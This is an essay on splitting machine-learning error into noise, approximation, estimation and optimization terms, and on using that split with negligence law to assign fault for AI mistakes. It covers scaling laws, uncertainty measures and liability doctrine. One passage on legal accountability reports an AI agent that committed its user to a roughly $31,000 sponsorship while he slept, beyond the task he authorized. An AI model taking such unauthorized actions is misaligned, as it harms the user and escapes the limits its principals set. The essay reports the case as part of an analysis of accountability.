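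Usability was once the largest part of the error, but it fell steadily between 2016 and 2019, and probe generalization is now the largest. The split also helps explain why which encoder is better depends on how many labels are available. With all of ImageNet's labels, the encoders SwAV and MSN reached 76% and 74% accuracy. With three labelled images per category, SwAV reached 37% and MSN 63%. A team that knew it would have only a few labels, but chose SwAV because it led on the usual full-data test, would have made an avoidable mistake.

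The split is less reliable for clearing anyone of fault. The researchers report that approximation error is negligible, but they estimate it from the training error of an ordinary supervised network with the same architecture. A network that can memorize its training images will have a training error near zero even if no setting of its weights does well on new ones. The researchers also assume that the noise is zero, and they acknowledge that introducing the limitations in a different order would divide the error differently. They chose the order that was easiest to estimate, which is fine for deciding what to research next, but the order can also change how much error an assessor assigns to the people who built the encoder and to those who trained the probe.

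### Splitting the errors of language models

In a similar study, *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) examined whether capable systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by being erratic. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. Much of the work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into bias, the part that persists on average, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". The tests included multiple-choice science questions, the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified and questions about AI safety.

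Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which had similar accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest questions, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers from o4-mini divided the variance by roughly the number of answers, to about a thirty-second with 32 answers, but left the bias unchanged.

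Hägele and colleagues suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM objects in a blog post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that their measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model that hardly ever erred would count as highly incoherent if most of its error came from variance, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. He also argues that a consistent error can come from a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal, and that larger models were no less coherent in most of the experiments.

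The first objection is clearly right. If a model passes a software test in 90% of its attempts, its error is 0.10, of which 0.01 is squared bias and 0.09 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 90%. For any single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model can become more "incoherent" just by getting better. This doesn't explain the result for longer attempts, since their accuracy was about the same. That result may instead arise because a long chain of reasoning can make more of the available answers look plausible, whichever model produces it.

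A reply on the paper's behalf accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for AI safety. A later version of Hägele and colleagues' blog post calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent".

The researchers never retrained the models, which matters for assigning fault. Their variance comes from random sampling of answers and from changes in the worked examples that accompany some questions, while the weights stay fixed. It therefore isn't the variance in Brown and Ali's equations, and it doesn't show that anyone collected too little data. It is more relevant to whoever operates the system. If a model's errors on a task are mostly variance, an operator can ask several times and compare the answers, and one who skips this when the stakes are high may be careless. Asking repeatedly isn't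 an option when each attempt has permanent effects, such as deleting a customer's files.

High bias is a reason to look at the developer, but it doesn't establish fault either. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what people intended, and they believe the second was insignificant in their tasks. The audit of SWE-bench Verified described earlier casts doubt on that, because a correct solution that fails a flawed test every time looks like bias in the model.

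*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) proposes a split closer to what an assessor needs. It measures how far language models' ratings of classroom transcripts are from a reference value, testing each of several models with each of several prompts. It then separates the variation in error associated with the choice of model or prompt, which developers control, from the variation associated with the transcript or the item being rated. A large share for the model shows that the choice of model matters, but the share depends on which models are compared, and adding one very inaccurate model would raise it.

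### Judging the pipeline as a whole

When the separate terms can't be estimated reliably, an assessor can still compare the whole training pipeline, including the data, architecture, training method, choice of seed and pre-release tests, with another that the team could have used. The assessor estimates how much lower the error would have been with the alternative, on the same population and with the same loss. This doesn't require the Bayes predictor, the best-in-class predictor or a unique minimizer. The comparison needs several runs of each pipeline where practical, so that the result doesn't depend on a lucky seed.

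D'Amour and colleagues' figures allow such a comparison, because they also tested 30 copies of a much larger network that Google had first trained on a separate collection of about 300 million images. On the pixelated photographs, these copies averaged 55.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, against 19.7% for ResNet-50. The difference of nearly 36 points is far too large to be due to seeds. It may come from the extra data, the larger network or both, but an assessor who only wants to know whether a better pipeline existed doesn't need to separate them.

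Whether that pipeline was feasible depends on who is being judged. The 300 million images are an internal Google collection, so a team at Google could have used them but a small company could not. The fair comparison for a small company is with what it could have bought, downloaded or trained at the time, such as a public model already trained on blurred and pixelated images.

The comparison can show that a team should have produced a better system without showing which member was at fault. The assessor can try to narrow this down by changing one stage at a time, but as the digit example showed, the benefit of one change can depend on the others. The choice of alternatives also matters, because a bad pipeline looks acceptable next to worse ones. If every feasible pipeline fails on pixelated images, the developer may have trained the network as well as anyone could, and the fault may lie with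 whoever decided to use it on a low-resolution camera.

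## Tracing a single mistake to a cause

A complaint usually concerns one mistake, but the four error terms are averages over a population. An assessor can calculate the same terms for a single input by replacing the risk with the pointwise error, which is the expected loss on that input. In the digit example, the pointwise error is 0.1 for a right answer and 0.9 for a wrong one, so each part of the excess error for a given pair is +0.8, −0.8 or zero.

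### The digit example, pair by pair

| Pair | Probability | Noise | Approximation | Estimation | Optimization | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 01 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | +0.8 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **0.10** | **0.08** | **0.08** | **0.24** | **0.50** |

The weighted sums match the earlier figures. Approximation error is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, estimation error is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and optimization error is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

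In the row for 11, the best linear classifier is wrong but the one trained on the unlucky sample is right, so the bad data helped anyone whose case was an 11. Estimation error can be negative at a single input, even though it can't be negative on average.

The averages also misstate how many of the model's mistakes were unavoidable. In 1,000 typical decisions the model makes 500 mistakes: 40 on 00, 270 on 01, 180 on 10 and 10 on 11. The Bayes predictor would have made only 50 of these, the ones on 00 and 11. Its Bayes risk of 0.10 corresponds to 100 mistakes, but the other 50 are on 01 and 10, in cases where a flipped label matches the model's wrong answer and the model is counted as correct. An operator who used the Bayes risk to call a fifth of the model's mistakes unavoidable would double the true figure.

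### Which repair comes first

After the engineer finishes the training run, the risk is 0.26. A richer class alone lowers it to 0.10, because the unlucky sample still has the right majority label for every pair. Better data alone lowers it to 0.18. If the engineer improves the data first, each repair lowers the risk by 0.08, whereas improving the class first lowers it by 0.16 and leaves no further reduction for better data to make.

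The standard decomposition corresponds to repairing training first, then the data, then the model class. Another order would give different shares of the error, as it would for the split in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*.

The but-for test, which lawyers use for causation, doesn't require choosing an order. A failure counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Applied to the average error, the test attributes 0.24 to the unfinished training and nothing to the data or the class, because repairing either one doesn't help while the run stops at "always 0". The remaining 0.16 of the excess error has no cause under this test.

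The but-for test fails more badly on a single mistake. The model answers 0 on the pair 10. If the engineer finishes the run, the model still answers 0 because of the sample. If someone repairs only the data or only the class, it still answers 0 because the run is unfinished. No single repair prevents the mistake, so the test clears all three people, even though the engineer and either of the other two could have prevented it together.

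Another method averages each repair's effect over every possible order of repair, of which there are six when there are three repairs. This average is called the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation. The table compares the methods and shows how much harm each failure would do in an otherwise sound system.

| Stage | Standard order | Repair this stage alone | Only this stage fails | Average over orders |
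|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.333 |
| Data | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.013 |
| Class | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.053 |
| **Total** | **0.40** | **0.24** | **0.48** | **0.40** |

For the mistake on 10, the average assigns two thirds to training and one sixth each to the data and the class. This seems more sensible than blaming no one, and the shares always add up to the whole excess error. But they depend on how the assessor divides the work into stages. If one department handled both the data and the class, and the assessor treats them as a single stage, the department's share rises from 0.067 to 0.080 although the system is unchanged. The average also gives repairs equal weight regardless of how long they take.

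Reporting the risk under all eight combinations of repairs is safer than reporting one set of shares. Readers can then see that the training run mattered most, and that the data mattered only if the class stayed the same.

### Retraining with one thing changed

For a real system, someone has to train the repaired versions, with several seeds each, to find out what they would do.

Suppose a hospital's model missed a tumour. The developer trains the original pipeline 20 times with different seeds, and 18 of the models miss it. When the developer adds 5,000 scans to the training data and repeats the test, only 3 of 20 miss it. The extra scans would have cut the chance of this mistake from about 90% to about 15%. If only 2 of the original 20 had missed the tumour, the developer could fairly say that this patient was unlucky in which model the hospital received.

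*Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) makes a related distinction between data uncertainty, defined with the dataset held fixed, and procedural uncertainty, defined with the settings of the training procedure held fixed.

Changing one thing at a time has the same weakness as the but-for test. Testing every combination of three repairs avoids it, but at 20 runs per combination this takes 160 training runs, which is easy for a small model but infeasible for a large language model.

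### Whether retrained models agree

A simpler test keeps the pipeline as it is and asks how often its models agree about one person. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, resample the training data many times, train a model on each resample and compare the answers. They define self-consistency as the chance that two of these models agree about a given case. If B₀ of B models answer 0 and B₁ answer 1, the estimate is

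self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

A value of 1 means that all the models agree, and about 0.5 means that they split evenly.

The researchers applied this to COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. With 101 random forests (models that combine many decision trees), about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means at least 19 models disagreed with the rest. For nearly a quarter, self-consistency was effectively 0.5, so the prediction depended on which model someone happened to deploy.

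The test matters for fault because it doesn't need the true outcome, so an operator can find out whether a particular prediction is close to arbitrary before acting on it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the system decline to answer in such cases. On census data about income, individual forests were wrong 17% of the time. When the system abstained below a self-consistency of 0.75, it was wrong on 8% of the cases it answered, and would have been wrong on close to 40% of those it declined. But almost half of the COMPAS cases would fall below the same threshold, and someone would still have to decide them.

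Disagreement among models doesn't identify the cause of a mistake. Models may disagree because they had too few examples, or because the outcome is close to 50/50 and tiny changes in the data change the answer. Agreement doesn't prove that the models are right, either. If the engineer in the digit example repeated the unfinished run 101 times, all 101 models would answer 0 to everything, so they would have perfect self-consistency and a risk of 0.50 each.

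### Estimating the avoidable error at one input

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, try to measure the avoidable part directly. They estimate the excess risk at a single input in three steps:

1. Run the system on labelled cases that it didn't train on, and record the loss on each.
2. Train a second model, the error predictor, to predict that loss from the input.
3. Subtract an estimate of the noise at that input.

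With plenty of labelled digit pairs, the error predictor would learn a loss of 0.9 for 01 and 10, and 0.1 for the other pairs. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.8 for 01 and 10, and zero for the others. These totals are correct, but they don't show that the mistake on 01 came from training and the one on 10 from the data. They also don't show that two large errors cancel on 11.

The method's main advantage over counting disagreements between models is that it can detect mistakes every model shares. In one demonstration, Lahlou and colleagues fitted a curve with an error band to points that left a gap in the middle, and the true curve ran outside the band in the gap. An error predictor trained on the fitted curve's actual errors gave more reasonable estimates.

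The noise estimate is again the weak point. Repeated measurements can supply it, as when biologists repeat an experiment, but a hospital can't observe the same patient's outcome more than once. Lahlou and colleagues allow the noise to be set to zero if no estimate is available, which makes the result an upper limit. That is fine for deciding where to look first but would overstate the case against a developer. The error predictor also needs labelled cases similar to the disputed one, which are scarce for unusual patients.

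*DEUP* uses "approximation uncertainty" to mean the error from limited data and computation. In learning theory, "approximation error" means the error from a model class that leaves out the truth, which *DEUP* calls "model uncertainty". An assessor who confused approximation uncertainty with approximation error would blame the wrong person.

### The dispute over noise and lack of knowledge

Many tools claim to divide the doubt about a single prediction into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. This looks like just what an assessor needs. The usual method compares the probabilities that several models give:

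total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each model + disagreement between models

If every model gives a patient a 50% chance of illness, the method attributes the uncertainty to noise. If half the models give 0% and half give 100%, the average is still 50%, but the method attributes the uncertainty to lack of knowledge.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, show that researchers disagree on what aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty mean. Suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one that predicts an outcome with 0% probability and one that predicts it with 100%. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge, by how much the plausible models disagree call this the greatest possible, while those who measure it by how many models remain plausible call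 it close to the least.

Researchers also disagree about how to classify approximation error, and the answer affects whether the designer is at fault. Some use "aleatoric" for all the error that the best model in the chosen class would still make with unlimited data. This definition makes the 0.08 of approximation error in the digit example "irreducible", which excuses the designer for picking too narrow a class. Others count approximation error as epistemic because a better class would remove it.

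The estimates are also hard to tell apart in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and others in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports that the epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.985 with the true noise for a pretrained model and 0.312 for a model trained from scratch. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes earlier findings that the epistemic estimate shrinks as models grow, even when they have little training data, so a developer could make a system look better informed just by making it bigger.

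Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty contradicts the usual definition, which is the uncertainty that more training data would remove. In a medical version of his counterexample, all the training cases come from one clinic, where the outcome is a coin flip. The disputed patient attends another clinic, where a single unknown fact determines every outcome. One case from that clinic would reveal the fact. The measure classes all the uncertainty about this patient as epistemic, yet more data from the first clinic would never reduce it.

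Young distinguishes doubt that more of the same data would remove from doubt that only data from a different source would remove. This distinction helps in judging a data collector, whose sample may have been large enough but from the wrong place. He also tested whether disagreement between models tracks the true amount of epistemic uncertainty. In a small experiment where that amount stayed at 0.368, disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. The networks had all learned the same hedged answer without gaining any information about the disputed case. His examples are deliberately artificial, and he expects ordinary practice to fall between the extremes he analyses.

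### Language models make the split harder

Language models add further sources of variation, which researchers classify in different ways. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) counts variation between paraphrases of a question as epistemic, and *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025) does the same for variation between methods of choosing the next word. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) counts disagreement between interpretations of a prompt as aleatoric. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) classifies wrong answers by tone, as "epistemic" if the reasoning sounds confident and "aleatoric" if it hedges. Under that rule, if a model has never seen a fact and says so while guessing, its error counts as aleatoric even though missing knowledge caused it.

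There is also no known practical way to estimate the standard epistemic measure for models of this size, according to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026).

In conversation, whether ambiguity is irreducible also depends on whether the system can ask questions. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. The ambiguity is irreducible if the chatbot has to answer at once, but easy to remove if it can ask which country the user means. Whoever decided that the chatbot shouldn't ask questions therefore can't call the resulting errors noise.

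Some good evidence supports the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one estimate on prediction errors and the other on ambiguous labels. This made the two estimates much less correlated on five benchmarks without making the predictions worse. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the epistemic estimate tracked mistakes, while the aleatoric estimate was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. Both methods need specially built models, so they don't help with a system that is already in use.

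In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) accept that no definition is universal. They have released 13 partly synthetic datasets with known true values. Anyone who wants to rely on such an estimate in a dispute could at least test the method on these datasets first.

For language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) gives only an upper bound on the noise and a lower bound on the lack of knowledge. A reliable upper bound on noise would limit how much error anyone could excuse as bad luck. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) replaces the two-way split with three categories, namely ambiguous prompts, gaps in knowledge and randomness in generating the answer.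 These categories are more useful for assigning fault, because different people often write the prompt, train the model and choose the sampling settings.

Kirchhof and colleagues think the old terms are still useful, for instance in choosing which examples to label next, as long as authors say exactly what they mean by them. Expert witnesses should do the same, because calling an error "mostly aleatoric" without defining the term is not evidence that nobody could have prevented it.

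### What an outsider can establish

An assessor who can only send inputs to a system and read its answers can still use labelled cases similar to the disputed one to find out whether the mistake was a fluke or part of a pattern. If another system with the same inputs reliably gets those cases right, someone could have built a system that avoided the error. Small changes to the input can show which detail the answer depended on.

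Asking a language model the same question many times also helps trace a mistake. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tries to infer the source of the model's uncertainty only from how its answers vary. But the weights stay fixed, as in the experiments by Hägele and colleagues, so the variation doesn't show what retraining would have changed. Young leaves open whether outside testing can reveal that a system needed a different kind of data.

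The digit example shows why answers alone can't identify the cause. Suppose an outside assessor finds that a system always answers 0. The training run may have stopped before it changed anything. Or the run may have finished, but with a model class that contained only "always 0" and "always 1". Or the collector may have gathered only the pairs 00 and 11, for which "always 0" is perfect. The three systems give identical answers to every query, but the main failure lies with the engineer in the first, the designer in the second and the collector in the third. To tell them apart, the assessor needs the training log, the code and the data, which the developer usually holds.

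## From measured error to a verdict of fault

Even if the developer hands over the training log, the code and the data, and an assessor estimates each of the four terms, the largest term doesn't necessarily show who is most at fault. The terms don't show whether anyone could have reduced the error, should have known to do so, or could have done it at a reasonable cost.

### One budget for all the terms

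Whether anyone could have reduced a term is harder to judge than it sounds, because the terms compete for the same resources. Bottou and Bousquet treat three choices as one decision: the model class, the number of examples, and the tolerance (how far above its minimum the training loss may stay). The team makes all three choices together so as to minimize

approximation error + estimation error + optimization error

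while staying within the number of examples available and a limit on computing time. Each choice typically has these effects:

| Change | Approximation error | Estimation error | Optimization error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger class | Falls | Rises | Depends | Rises |
| More examples | Same | Falls | Depends | Rises |
| Looser tolerance | Same | Same | Rises | Falls |

If a team has used up its time, it can only use a larger model class by training on fewer examples or stopping the search sooner. Bottou and Bousquet therefore treat the number of examples as a choice, and a team may do best by leaving some of its data unused. An assessor who found a million unused examples might call the team careless even though leaving them out was the best use of its time. The fair test is whether the team could have lowered the total error within the same limits.

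Somebody also chose the limits, which Bottou and Bousquet take as given. A manager who allows one day of computing to train a tumour detector may be at fault even if the engineer uses that day perfectly.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

Two language models from DeepMind show a team moving error from one term to another. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computing between a bigger model and more text. They fitted the results with the formula

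loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters (adjustable weights) and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The loss is −ln q for each token, where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, which the researchers built to test their results, used a similar amount of compute but had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a size term of 0.052 and a data term of 0.251 for Gopher, and a size term of 0.083 and a data term of 0.163 for Chinchilla.

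Judged by the size term alone, Chinchilla's designers did 60% worse. But Chinchilla was the better model, and it beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. (By the usual estimate of 6 × N × D, Chinchilla used about 17% more computing. With exactly Gopher's amount it would have seen 1.2 trillion tokens, and its data term would still have been only 0.170.)

### How firm the terms are

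In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a plot in the original paper and refitted the same formula. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. One of the original researchers traced the difference to a fitting program that had stopped too early, so the original values contained an optimization error.

| | Gopher, 2022 fit | Gopher, refit | Chinchilla, 2022 fit | Chinchilla, refit |
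|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size term | 0.052 | 0.050 | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.251 | 0.132 | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.99 | 2.00 | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The two fits give nearly the same total loss for Gopher but divide it very differently. The part above the floor falls from 0.303 in the first fit to 0.182 in the second, and Gopher's disadvantage against Chinchilla falls from 0.057 to 0.026. The first fit therefore supports a stronger case against Gopher. The results are also sensitive to rounding. Replacing the first fit's data exponent of 0.28 with 0.284, which rounds to the same value, would lower Gopher's data term from 0.251 to 0.226.

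The practical advice has held up better than the terms. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size for Gopher's compute budget in three ways. The formula gave 40 billion parameters, and the other two methods gave 67 and 63 billion. The refit gives about 70 billion, which agrees with the other two methods. In 2024, DeepSeek and Meta published fits for their own models in which size and data also grow at roughly equal rates. DeepSeek found, however, that better data shifted the balance towards larger models.

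These terms match the four in the decomposition only loosely. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the loss of an ideal predictor of text, which makes it a stand-in for the Bayes risk. They interpret the size term as the shortfall of a perfectly trained model of limited size, which is roughly approximation error. The data term mixes estimation and optimization error, because the models trained on mostly fresh text, so more data also meant more training, and the formula can't separate the two effects. E is the loss that remains when the fitted curve is extended to infinite size and data, not a direct measurement, so it also includes any loss that more size and data would not remove, such as loss caused by a limit on how much preceding text the model can use.

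### Was Gopher's error excusable?

Gopher's designers had control, since the same company built a better model with a similar amount of computing. It is less clear what they could have known. The standard advice, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, was to respond to a tenfold increase in computing by making the model 5.5 times as large and using only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. Gopher, GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 were all trained on 300 billion tokens, so Gopher's designers were following both the research and industry custom.

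Following industry custom isn't a complete excuse. In 1932 the American judge Learned Hand held a tugboat company liable for barges that sank in a storm, because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Most of the industry did without them too. For Gopher, the question is whether a test using little compute would have exposed the bad advice. There was some reason to run one, because many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters and Gopher was thousands of times larger. Each of the largest runs in Hoffmann and colleagues' comparison of model sizes at fixed budgets took about half a percent of Gopher's compute, so a dozen would have taken about 6%.

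But a team that ran such a test in 2020 might have repeated the original mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues blame Kaplan's use of a single learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. Tomer Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced the older advice and traced it to other causes: how Kaplan counted the final layer's computation, a warm-up phase that was too long for small models, and optimizer settings that didn't suit each model's size. Experts still disagreed about the cause four years later, so it was hardly careless to miss it in 2020.

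Gopher's extra error therefore looks mostly excusable, and DeepMind deserves credit for testing the advice soon afterwards. A developer who copied Gopher's proportions in 2023 would have needed a reason. A developer may also have good reasons to depart from Chinchilla's proportions. For example, a smaller model is cheaper to run, so a developer who expects millions of users may deliberately accept a larger size term.

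### When not knowing is itself a fault

The philosopher Holly Smith analysed excuses of this kind in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). Her cases have two stages. In the "benighting act", someone fails to learn something they should have learned. In the later "unwitting wrongful act", they do harm because they don't know it. In one of her examples, a doctor fails to read a journal article that would have warned him against giving a premature baby too much oxygen, and he later damages a baby's eyes by doing so.

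With a learned system, the first stage is often a failure to run a test. The developer of an eye-disease detector may never have tried it on images from an unfamiliar camera, or a team may never have checked whether more data would help. The assessor should then look mainly at the earlier decision, when the test would have been easy to run, because by the time the system made the mistake, it may have been too late to prevent it.

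It's harder to say how much to blame a developer for the harm itself. Two developers may skip the same test, but only one of their systems may ever be used with the camera on which it fails. The developers were equally careless and differed only in luck. An assessor can find both equally at fault for skipping the test and still make only one of them pay for an injury.

Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman have raised a more radical objection. If ignorance excuses people unless they are to blame for it, we must also ask whether they are to blame for failing to learn. Perhaps the developer didn't realize the test was necessary, and wasn't to blame for that either. This regress ends only with someone who knowingly did wrong, and there may be few such people. Negligence law avoids the regress by using the standard of what a reasonable person in the same role would have known. This works in practice,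 though it means a developer can be legally negligent without being blameworthy in Rosen's sense.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does. He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they know about and control, and that a machine that keeps learning in use can act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator knows about or controls. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept a "responsibility gap".

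Matthias's argument is much stronger for a single output than for an error rate, which a competent developer can estimate in advance. Releasing a machine that will keep changing, with or without monitoring, is also an ordinary human decision. Matthias is still right that some harms will have nobody at fault. That is a good reason for insurance or for liability without fault, but not for blaming someone who was careful.

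Lawyers have a similar dispute. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses the view that failures of AI agents are foreseeable as a class even when nobody could foresee the particular one. Yao accepts that this establishes some duty of care, but objects that it doesn't divide the fault between user and developer. In one case, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000. Yao would use the interaction log to find the step where the agent departed from the task the user had authorized. California's AB 316 already stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a defence in itself.

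### What prevention is worth

The best-known test of whether a precaution was worth its cost also comes from Learned Hand. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, he compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and each mistake does $50 of harm. An assessor finds an avoidable error rate of 0.08, which amounts to 0.08 × 100,000 × $50 = $400,000 of expected harm. More labels would have cost $150,000. If they would have removed all of the avoidable error, the developer should have bought them.

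But more labels mainly reduce estimation error, and the 0.08 may include other kinds of error. The labels have to remove at least 0.03 to be worth $150,000. If they would remove only 0.02, they would prevent only $100,000 of harm, and the developer wasn't careless to go without them. Somebody else may still be at fault for the other 0.06.

A precaution can also pass the test as a whole even though part of it would fail. Suppose the developer can buy the labels in three batches.

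| Batch | Cost | Error removed | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $50,000 | 0.055 | $275,000 |
| Second | $50,000 | 0.020 | $100,000 |
| Third | $50,000 | 0.005 | $25,000 |

The developer should buy the first two batches but can reasonably skip the third. The last 0.005 of error is then avoidable but excusable. This judgment must use figures that a careful developer could have estimated beforehand, for example from a learning curve.

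The most practical objection is that people rarely know the numbers. Hand wrote in 1949 that the burden of care was the only one of the three factors that anyone could ever quantify, and often not even that. A second objection is that if L measures lost income, a mistake about a poor person counts for less than the same mistake about a rich one, so the rule demands less care for the people least able to bear the harm.

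The most serious objection is to the comparison itself, because the developer saves the money while strangers bear the risk. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, contrasts economic theories of negligence, which aim to prevent accidents efficiently, with theories of corrective justice, in which the question is whether one person has wronged another. On the second view, a developer still wrongs the people it injures, even if protecting them would have cost more than the injuries. Defenders of the rule can reply that no one can take unlimited care, and that without some comparison of costs every avoidable error would be somebody's fault. A reasonable compromise is to treat the rule as a minimum, so that failing it is strong evidence of fault, but passing it shouldn't excuse a severe or permanent injury to someone who had nothing to gain from the system.

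### Errors that become statistics

Selbst's main worry is that negligence law will stop compensating people injured through the use of AI tools. Most such tools advise a human user. Suppose a hospital misdiagnoses 10% of its cancer screenings and a new tool reduces this to 5%. Using the tool is clearly reasonable. But machines make different mistakes from people, so most of the 5% may be patients whom the doctors would have diagnosed correctly. The doctor often has no principled way to tell which of the tool's answers are wrong. She won't be found negligent for missing an error she couldn't have detected, so these patients may have no claim against her.

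A standard of reasonable care can rise with experience, but only for errors that people can learn to recognize. Selbst describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, probably because hospitals had treated such patients quickly. Its designers had made it easy to interpret, so doctors could see the mistake. Staff at the Duke hospital system also gradually learned how to work with a tool that detects sepsis.

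*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes how developers can use the same statistics as an excuse. It builds on a 1996 argument by Helen Nissenbaum, one of its co-authors, that programmers escaped blame by treating bugs as inevitable. The excuse is more plausible for machine learning, where nobody expects perfect accuracy. In the paper's example, a skin-cancer detector has an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can call every mistake expected if it performs as promised, and can blame a bug if it does worse.

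Both replies need checking. An expected error isn't necessarily unavoidable, because 6% is this model's error rate and the noise floor might be 2%. The second reply is easier to test. At an error rate of 6%, we would expect about 60 mistakes among 1,000 patients, and the probability of 90 or more by chance is less than one in a thousand. A result that bad is a reason to look for a cause, such as a change in the patients or a flawed test before release.

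What people accept as inevitable also changes with time. Cooper and colleagues note that better debugging tools can lead people to see a bug they once considered inevitable as sloppy work. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case about invented legal citations, which some lawyers have excused by saying they didn't know a chatbot could make things up. In the paper's mathematical model of one small part of a language model, the output flips from sound legal reasoning to fabrication after six correct steps. The mathematical model uses illustrative numbers, so it shows how a flip could happen but hardly explains real fabrications. The paper's conclusion doesn't depend on this model, since professional bodies have been telling lawyers since 2024 to understand these tools' limits before using them.

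### Better designs and individual victims

Suing the manufacturer is the main alternative to suing the user. American law recognizes three kinds of product defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as a soda bottle that explodes does, and the maker is liable however careful it was. A missing warning is a defect if leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. Under the common test for a design defect, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design existed and that the product wasn't reasonably safe without it.

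This test is close to both the Hand rule and the comparison of whole training pipelines described earlier. A claimant would use evidence such as Uber's later changes to its path prediction. Hindsight is the main danger, because after a crash, testing one more scenario always looks like a small burden compared with a death. But a designer can't test an endless list of scenarios, and courts are supposed to ask what the designer could reasonably have known to test beforehand.

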